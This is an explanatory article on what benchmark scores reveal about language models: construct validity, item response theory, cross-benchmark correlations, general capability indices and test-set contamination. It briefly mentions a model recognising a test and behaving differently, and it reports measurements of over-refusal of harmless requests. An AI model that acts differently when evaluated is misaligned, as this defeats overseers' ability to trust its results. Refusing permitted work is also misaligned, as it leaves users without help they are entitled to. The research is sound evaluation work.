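# What benchmark scores show about a language model's competence and internal processes

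## What does it mean to infer competence from a score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The score is usually the share of items a model got right, so a model that answers 400 of 500 mathematics questions correctly scores 80%. Companies, scientists and governments then draw much broader conclusions, such as that the model can reason mathematically, that an engineer could rely on it, or that it works problems out step by step as a mathematician would. Each of these conclusions requires different assumptions that the score does not establish.

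### Benchmarks and language models

In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted the Common Task Framework to measure whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Researchers received a narrow problem and data for building a solution, which was then evaluated on data they had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount this history with some irony in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, since the framework replaced grand claims about machine intelligence with modest claims about small problems, but researchers now cite benchmarks to support grand claims again.

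A benchmark represents a task, sometimes poorly. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) distinguishes the description of a task in words ("decide whether the second sentence follows from the first") from the dataset of examples that represents it. A dataset of accurately captioned giraffe photographs, for example, contains only correct examples of image description, but it represents that task badly because it includes no other subjects. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and a score measures performance on one dataset.

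A language model predicts text. It works on tokens, which are pieces of text that are often whole words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A tester can score that answer, or can instead check to which of several given options the model assigns the highest probability.

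Nearly all current models compute these probabilities with a deep neural network called the Transformer (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer across positions in the text and computes new ones. The last layer's output becomes the probabilities. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The process behind an answer is the sequence of internal computations that leads from the input to that answer.

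A language model develops its internal processes during training, without anyone writing them down in advance. In the first stage, the model predicts a token in a real text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and uses the error to make small changes to the weights. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further for particular uses. They can therefore print every activation and still not know what computation the model is performing.

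When Schlangen wrote in 2020, researchers commonly trained a model on one part of a benchmark and tested it on another. A good score then showed that a learning algorithm could learn the task from that dataset. Developers now train one general model and test it on many benchmarks, at least in principle without preparing it for any of them. This makes the model more like a person taking an intelligence test, so it makes sense again to ask what the model itself can do.

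### Competence and performance

Linguists face a version of this problem when they study people. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of the language in concrete situations. Ordinary speech is full of false starts and changes of plan because memory runs out and attention shifts. Performance directly reflects competence only in the ideal speaker-listener that Chomsky's theory describes, who has no such limits. For real speakers, linguists have to infer competence from performance.

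The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" knows how to conjugate the verb, while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge altogether. A failure alone does not show whether the knowledge is missing, so psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so clumsy hands may explain the dropping. The same approach gave the opposite result with the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Researchers thought an ape's vocal tract might be all that kept it from learning language, so they taught Nim sign language among human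 signers. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

It is disputed whether a language model has "knowledge", which makes these definitions awkward to apply. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success on a task under ideal conditions. A system can then succeed without competence, like a student who cheats, or fail despite having it, like a student who panics. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers explain away language models' successes but take their failures at face value, even when a failure comes from an auxiliary demand, which is something the test requires that is not part of the competence being tested.

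Whether a system counts as competent depends on what "ideal conditions" include. If they could include any help at all, a system that copies an answer placed in front of it would count as competent. Millière and Rathkopf rule this out by discounting only obstacles that are conceptually separate from the ability in question. Someone still has to judge which obstacles are separate from the ability, and they cannot determine this from the test data.

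Competence also differs from process. Chomsky warned that a grammar is not a model of a speaker, because it doesn't specify how anyone produces a sentence. Millière and Rathkopf use a notion of competence that rules out some processes but is compatible with more than one. They argue that a system that relies on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it can't answer a sum outside the table. A network that has learned a general algorithm is competent, even if the algorithm is very different from what people do.

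### Formal and functional competence

People over-interpret fluent language more readily than any other performance. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the habit of inferring knowledge and reasoning from fluency, which works well with humans because a person who produces long stretches of coherent text usually has both. Some critics make the reverse mistake and take a model's lapses in common sense as proof that it is a bad model of language. To separate skill with language from knowledge and reasoning, Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic competence in two.

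Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of a language right. It includes agreement, as in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where the verb agrees with "dogs" even though "bedroom" is closer. It also includes unusual constructions such as "a beautiful five days in New York", which English allows even though "a days" is wrong. Functional linguistic competence consists of the abilities, not specific to language, that a person needs to use language in the world. Mahowald and colleagues examine four of them: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and social cognition.

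Their reason for separating language from thought comes from studies of the human brain. Brain imaging shows a network of areas that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or listen to music. Some people with global aphasia, a nearly complete loss of language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. This is good evidence that the two capacities are separate in humans. For language models, it is only a reason to test them separately, because a network trained on text might organise them differently.

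Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of early 2024 to be near human level in formal competence in English and patchy in functional competence. That assessment is now dated. In the more recent textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) still find the distinction useful and describe functional competence as real but uneven, though several of the experiments they rely on used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which later models have long surpassed. The distinction remains useful because it concerns what a test covers, and a grammar benchmark is evidence about formal competence whatever the score.

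### Four inferences from one score

Take again the model with 400 right answers out of 500. Four separate steps lead from there to the things people say about it:

1. From the observed score to the expected score on similar items: it would get about 80% of further questions of this kind.
2. From the expected score to a named ability: it can reason mathematically.
3. From the ability to success in other settings: it can check an engineer's calculations.
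4. From success to the process behind it: it derives its answers step by step.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give such inferences a common form, M ∧ A → I, in which a measurement M supports an inference I only together with a set of assumptions A. If A is false, the score no longer supports I, but I may still be true.

Statisticians understand the step to similar items best. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together suffice for it. The items must be independent of the model, so that, for instance, the developer has not trained on them; they must be independent draws from one population of items; and there must be enough of them. If so, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 500 this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points, and an interval of two standard errors each way runs from roughly 76% to 84%.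 Four times as many items would halve the error. A rival model with 82% on a separate set of 500 such items would give no good reason to call it better, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. (If both models answer the same questions, an item-by-item comparison can be sharper.)

The formula can understate the standard error when the items are not independent. Suppose the 500 questions come in 100 groups of five, each group about one passage, and the model tends to get a whole group right or wrong. The benchmark then provides closer to 100 independent observations than 500, and the standard error rises to about 4 points. The right calculation also depends on which quantity an evaluator wants. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific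 questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about these 500 questions does not need to account for error from sampling questions.

Even so, it is hard to say what counts as "similar". ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, has around 100 test images per class, so its sampling error is a small fraction of a point. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Recht and colleagues collected new images in 2019 by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but the order of the models stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were created. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore trust rankings on ImageNet more than absolute scores.

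This arithmetic is irrelevant to the other three inferences. With 500,000 questions, the standard error would shrink to less than a tenth of a point, but we would know no more about whether the model can reason mathematically.

Inferring an ability from the expected score assumes that success on the items requires that ability. Schlangen spells out the argument that most benchmark papers leave implicit: a system must have certain capabilities to be good at the task, competent language users have them too, and so a model that does well has made progress towards competent language use. He quotes Williams and colleagues, who in 2018 recommended a test of whether one sentence follows from another, arguing that a model "must handle phenomena like lexical entailment, quantification, coreference", along with tense and belief. Schlangen notes that this "must" may hold for people but not for models,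 because a model can exploit statistical regularities in the dataset that no human test-taker would pick up. The same score can therefore be good evidence of an ability in the people the test was tried on but not in a model.

Researchers commonly leave this assumption unexamined. An Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), says that the research community often reports benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so that a good score on a mathematics benchmark is taken for a general ability to reason mathematically. Researchers have built similar benchmarks for a stable sense of morality and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Freiesleben and Zezulka would want evidence that the items capture the essential parts of the ability the benchmark is named for, and that the scoring rule rewards the right thing. For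 an ability that nobody can observe directly, they also want a theory of what it is and how it relates to other abilities, which is much harder to provide. Psychologists discuss these requirements under the heading of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

Even a well-founded claim that a model has an ability does not establish where else the model will succeed. Inferring success in other settings assumes that performance stays stable when the wording, subject matter, scoring method and surrounding equipment change. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, 16 models trained on ImageNet ranked in almost exactly the same order on other image collections, but small corruptions of the images made scores fall sharply. They place the inference to other settings before the inference to a named ability, because success on neighbouring benchmarks is evidence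 for the ability. A company choosing a model for a job tends to reason in the opposite order, from the named ability to the job.

A language model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory in most tests and products. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may have a capacity with a harness that it lacks without one. They give the example of the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which adding steps for explicit reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. A score obtained with one harness supports claims about that combination of model and harness, and applying it to the same model in different software requires another extrapolation.

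Inferring the process behind a model's answers from its score requires the strongest assumption, which is that every other process that could have produced the same answers can be excluded. Freiesleben and Zezulka's table of inferences does not include this one. For example, there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a stored table of sums would answer every addition question about them correctly, and so would a procedure that adds column by column and carries. A score on those questions cannot distinguish the two methods. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, make the general case with an imaginary "Newformer", a new kind of model that beats every Transformer on most benchmarks. Researchers would learn from the scores that it does better but not how, because benchmarks alone cannot reveal mechanisms or the shortcuts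 a model relies on. Researchers can also set aside the question of process, as Alan Turing did in 1950 when he proposed a purely behavioural test for thinking machines.

### Three kinds of evidence about a process

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for a system that handles information. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, for example the sum of two numbers. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, such as carrying digits or looking the sum up. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears, transistors or nerve cells. A benchmark score is evidence about the computational level, and only for the inputs tested, but claims that a model "reasons" or "merely memorises" are mostly about the algorithmic level.

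Van Duijn and colleagues sort the available evidence into three kinds, which they call similar but not identical to Marr's levels. They illustrate the three kinds with a standard test of theory of mind. Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, and while he is away somebody moves it to a green one. The test-taker has to say where Maxi will look for it.

Behavioural evidence comes from asking the model the question and scoring its answer. This works with any system, even if its weights are secret, and allows direct comparison with people. But a model that correctly answers "blue" may be tracking what Maxi believes, drawing on a copy of the story in its training data or relying on some surface cue. Changing the story, for instance by giving the cupboards transparent doors, rules out some of these explanations, but the evidence is still indirect.

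Representational evidence concerns the information in a model's activations. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations, to recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. If the probe succeeds, the distinction the test depends on is present inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may have learned the task on its own, and that a model may not use information that a probe can find.

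Researchers can address the second caution with mechanistic evidence, which comes from an intervention. They deliberately change a model's activations or weights and see how the output changes. If they shift the encoded belief from blue to green and the model now answers "green", the representation probably helps produce the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this the strongest kind of evidence for claims about cognition, and also find it the scarcest. It requires access to the weights, so most outside researchers can study only small models and narrow tasks. The developers of the largest models run such experiments on their own systems, but others can seldom repeat them. Van Duijn and colleagues found almost no representational evidence, and no mechanistic evidence, for models that act as agents inside a harness.

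## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

An anxiety questionnaire is harder to justify than a typing test, because anyone can check a typing score by watching the typist, but nobody can observe anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to validate tests of such attributes, which they called constructs. Researchers need a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe, and they then test the theory's predictions. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, people's scores should rise before an operation and correlate only weakly with the size of their vocabulary. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory could be wrong.

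Reasoning is a construct too. A theory of it might predict that a model does worse as problems need more steps, and that learning more geography hardly helps. If scores on a reasoning benchmark followed this pattern, they would be some evidence that it measures reasoning, and much stronger evidence than a high score alone.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides construct validity into narrower questions. Content validity is whether the items cover all the important aspects of the construct. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME questions would therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers. Predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance. Ecological validity is whether the test resembles the real settings people care about.

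A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different constructs. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two tests can also agree because they use the same method. People who tick "agree" whatever the question will score high on questionnaires about both anxiety and sociability. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design therefore measures every construct with every method and compares the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.

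Here is how the design would work for reasoning and knowledge, with invented correlations:

| Two tests | If the concept drives scores | If the format drives scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and reasoning (free response) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (multiple choice) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (free response) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

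Someone who had only the two multiple-choice tests couldn't tell whether a correlation between them came from the abilities or from the format.

### How benchmark authors justify their benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed how far benchmark authors deal with these questions. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. Next, 29 experts reviewed the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about how the authors defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and defended their conclusions.

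| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
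| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even when authors gave a definition, the reviewers judged it to be contested in 47.8% of cases. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of their items that way.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A missing justification doesn't make a benchmark invalid, since its authors may have built a good test and said little about why it is good.

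GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, is an example of a benchmark that can be valid for one claim but doubtful for a broader one. Its creators offered it as a probe of informal reasoning and attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so a model could fail by misreading the question, reasoning badly or miscalculating. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, although they think contamination has probably inflated scores over time. They are less comfortable with treating the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. They suggest rating how much of each skill a problem requires, as Zhou and colleagues do in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*.

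### Comparing benchmarks using models' answers

A benchmark's documentation can only show whether its authors thought about validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the benchmarks themselves by running 53 models on 56 of them. Seventeen concern capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 concern safety, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. The open models have between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters (weights), and the closed ones include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small version of GPT-5.

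Desai and colleagues had to adapt Campbell and Fiske's method. Psychologists usually compare a new test with one they have already validated, but few if any benchmarks have been validated that way, and nobody designed these benchmarks to pair every concept with every format. The researchers therefore gave a shared label to benchmarks whose papers described similar concepts, using the categories of an earlier collection called HELM where they could. They then used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores, to test whether benchmarks with the same label rank the models in a similar order. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones, and four on which answer formatting seemed to drive the rankings, leaving 48.

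Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed. Their average correlation was 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label, and some pairs of refusal benchmarks, or of bias benchmarks, had correlations around or below zero. But excluding summarisation, which was an outlier, capability benchmarks with different labels agreed just as well, with the same average correlation to two decimal places. So, on average, knowing that two of these benchmarks share a label such as "reasoning" doesn't help predict how similarly they will rank the models.

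### Tests on individual items

Rankings discard the information about which questions each model got right. Desai and colleagues recovered it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human tests. The simplest version gives each test-taker one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

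A model of ability 1 has a 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, and a 1/(1 + e¹) ≈ 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

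For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this equation twice. One version gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They held back 20% of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, the version with separate abilities should predict better.

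| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

Assuming separate abilities helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that "reasoning" and "knowledge" name two distinct abilities.

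The method can detect real differences between abilities. Refusal benchmarks could not catch over-refusal, the mistake of turning down harmless requests, so researchers built separate benchmarks for it. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at accepting harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42, and treating the two as separate abilities helped most for these pairs of benchmarks.

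The test conditions may have made reasoning and knowledge look more alike than they are. For most multiple-choice benchmarks, Desai and colleagues told the models to reply with only a letter and limited replies to five tokens. A model that doesn't reason before its visible reply had no room to work through a problem in writing. With more room, its score on a reasoning benchmark might depend more on working through the problem. The finding is limited to these benchmarks and conditions, and it doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model.

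The item-level results also depend on an equation that treats each benchmark as a measure of one ability. For a few pairs of benchmarks, these results disagree with the rankings. The rankings on CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, correlate at 0.57, which suggests that the two measure something in common. Yet assuming separate abilities improved the predictions for that pair by 0.063. Desai and colleagues don't treat either analysis as decisive there.

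### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues next tested whether benchmarks correlate because they share a format, the problem that worried Campbell and Fiske. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free responses that a program matches against a stored answer, and free responses that another language model grades. They then used a regression to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept.

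When they counted only two formats, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. This version deserves less weight because all but one of the refusal benchmarks in the comparison use a language model as the grader, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. Splitting the benchmarks by grader is therefore nearly the same as splitting refusal from everything else, so the regression provides little basis for separating the effect of format from that of concept. The one refusal benchmark not graded by a language model is multiple-choice, and its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the other refusal benchmarks.

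Several bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because they produce one score for gender and another for race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark for different groups had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. A claim that one model has less gender bias than another could therefore depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

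### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In one item, the passage says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is simply bad at recognizing when information is missing.

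An earlier factor analysis had linked BBQ's accuracy score to reasoning, so Desai and colleagues tested that link directly. They computed the score's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the sign, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning than with bias. As a check, they ran the same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, using three capabilities. The differences were between −0.62 and −0.52, so OR-Bench correlates much more strongly with benchmarks that share its label than with benchmarks for any of the three capabilities.

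This matters in practice because, of the bias benchmarks Desai and colleagues studied, accuracy on BBQ was the only one they found in OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could raise a model's accuracy score by making it reason better, without changing its prejudices. BBQ has a separate bias score, which developers report less often.

Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, are related to a model's knowledge. The model is given details such as a person's age, education, race and gender, and must predict whether that person earns more than $50,000. It loses points if its predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of real income inequality may produce larger differences and so score worse.

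They are more cautious about interpreting the weak agreement among safety benchmarks. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not correlate, and they don't consider this a flaw. "Safety" may be a similar composite, and what counts as safe can depend on the user and the situation. The labels are also broad because benchmark authors often describe their concepts vaguely. If two benchmarks of "bias" disagree, one may be a bad test, or their authors may mean different things by the word.

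The main results don't seem to depend on including old or weak models. Desai and colleagues repeated nine key comparisons separately on models released before October 2024 and on later ones, and eight held in both halves. In the ninth, the OR-Bench check, the effect had the same direction, but the smaller samples left too much uncertainty to confirm it.

### The case for a general ability

Desai and colleagues note as a further limitation that they did not control for general ability, which might raise a model's scores on nearly every benchmark. If such an ability exists, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks would rank models similarly because both measure it. The scores would still be informative, even though the benchmarks' names would be misleading.

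Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A ROSETTA STONE FOR AI BENCHMARKS*, pursue this idea. Their work is the basis of an index of model capabilities run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted an equation much like the one for single items:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The method assigns each model a single capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. They estimate a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The predicted scores are close despite the large difference in capability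 because WinoGrande is easy for both models, and harder benchmarks separate them better. The method can also compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover.

Using one capability number per model, the equation's predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures measure how well the equation fits scores Ho and colleagues had already collected, which is easier than predicting new ones. For a better test, they used an independent measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the others, where it accounted for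 85% of the variation. Predictions from single benchmarks typically did worse, with a median of 62%.

The exceptions have a pattern. Claude models did better than their general capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A separate analysis of essentially the same data found a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. They also note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence. Their measure of general capability therefore depends partly on what people have chosen to test.

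*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines what the general factor consists of by comparing two traditions. Social scientists extract common factors from benchmark scores as they would from human test scores. Computer scientists start from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, but replace size with a few capability numbers computed from benchmark scores. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the social scientists' approach produces a dominant factor that appears to mostly reflect model size. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the computer scientists' method. Latent abilities can help predict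 scores, but a single overall ability may not be the best choice.

### Why one factor need not be one mechanism

Even a factor that predicts scores very well need not correspond to any single thing inside a model, because it describes how scores vary between models rather than a process within one.

Suppose reasoning and factual recall depend on separate parts of a network, but a larger training run improves both. Each model's reasoning score is s + u and its knowledge score is s + v, where s reflects the scale of training, and u and v vary independently of s and of each other. If the variance across models is 9 for s and 1 each for u and v, the two scores correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models of equal scale, s is constant and the correlation drops to zero. A sample that runs from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters could easily produce a strong common factor in this way.

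Many small mechanisms can together produce a general factor in benchmark scores, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued about human test scores in 1916. Suppose 100 independent components vary equally across models, and each benchmark score is the sum of 60 of them chosen at random. Two benchmarks then share 36 components on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Benchmarks therefore tend to correlate positively, and a factor analysis finds a general factor even though no component contributes to every benchmark.

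Two abilities that look separate in the statistics can likewise come from one mechanism. A single internal threshold for refusing requests could raise a model's refusal score and lower its over-refusal score. The equation with one shared ability can't represent scores that move in opposite directions, so it would make the two look like separate abilities. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which of its parts the benchmarks share, for instance by disabling parts and recording which scores fall.

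### The call for a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators can't avoid theoretical assumptions about capability and should state them. Even the plain average is based on classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. In practice, evaluators who use this theory count every question as equally informative. Item response theory lets questions differ in difficulty and, in a common extension, in how sharply they separate strong and weak test-takers.

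The choice can change how models compare. Suppose a test has two questions of medium difficulty, one that separates models sharply (with a weight of 2) and one that barely does (with a weight of 0.5). Two models each get a different question right, so both have an accuracy of 50%. In the extended version, the best-fitting ability is about 0.86 for the model that got the higher-weight question right and −0.86 for the other. Two questions are far too few for a real estimate, but models with equal accuracy can also get different ability estimates on a long test.

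Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills. The problem 3 + 4 − 1, for example, needs both addition and subtraction. An evaluator can assume that a model with both skills will usually get it right, while a model that lacks one can only guess. Jo and Wilson tried several theories on seven small open models. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on one because that task's questions were easier. When the researchers added world knowledge to the list of skills, estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers were the same, because missing knowledge could now explain some of the failures.

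Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish their results with a card that states what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve and which sources of variation the evaluators have taken into account. They also want evaluators to check, where possible, whether their conclusions hold under a different theory. Some researchers would object that benchmarks are engineering tools, valuable because they are quick and simple, or that predicting success in real use matters more than naming a hidden skill. Jo and Wilson accept both uses, but say that they still rest on assumptions, which cause trouble when people reuse the scores for other purposes. A developer can probably use average accuracy to tell whether last week's change helped, but it is not enough to show that the model has become better at reasoning. On the benchmarks Desai and colleagues tested, average accuracy could equally well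 be a measure of knowledge.

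## When does a high score overstate competence?

Suppose the model with 400 right answers out of 500 had memorised the answers to 100 of the questions. It then got 300 of the other 400 right, so 75% is a better estimate than 80% of how it would do on new questions. If a model has memorised a share c of the items and gets a share p of the others right, its score is c + (1 − c)p. If it had memorised half of the benchmark, the same 80% would mean it could solve only 60% of new questions. Evaluators rarely know c, because they usually can't search a model's training data.

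Memorised answers are only one cause of inflated scores. The test items or the scoring program may be faulty, the model may get credit without doing the task, or it may recognise the test and behave differently than it would elsewhere.

### How exposure to test items raises scores

A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, since most benchmarks are public and developers train models on web text. Each time a model trains on a solution, it becomes slightly more likely to predict each token of that solution from the ones before it, and after enough repetitions it can reproduce the solution from memory.

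In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination by deliberately adding copies of a benchmark's test set to models' training text. They used MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and were trained on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set added. For the largest model, one copy made up about 0.02% of the training text.

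Accuracy stayed near the baseline with up to about 10 copies, then jumped to its ceiling at around 100. A single copy did have an effect, but on the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this equation to the losses of models of different sizes:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation used in training. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so E is the lowest loss that any amount of training on that kind of data could reach. The estimate of E was 3.594 for clean data, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for each correct token. With 316 copies, it fell to 0.0347, or about 97% per token. Almost all the models trained with just one copy had a loss below the clean-data limit. If the equation holds far beyond the small models used to fit it, one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited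 extra computation on clean data would. However, one copy barely improved accuracy.

The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which suggests that the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. But models this small could solve almost none of the problems without memorisation, so the experiment can't show how memorisation and real ability combine in a large model.

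Recall was also easily disrupted. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model's less probable tokens are picked. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, since one wrong token can cause errors in everything after it.

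The timing of the exposure during training also matters. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that when the first stage of training included five copies of a test set, scores on GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, spiked on exposure and then fell back to the level of a clean model. Later training for particular uses could reopen the gap, which reached 4% for the smallest model.

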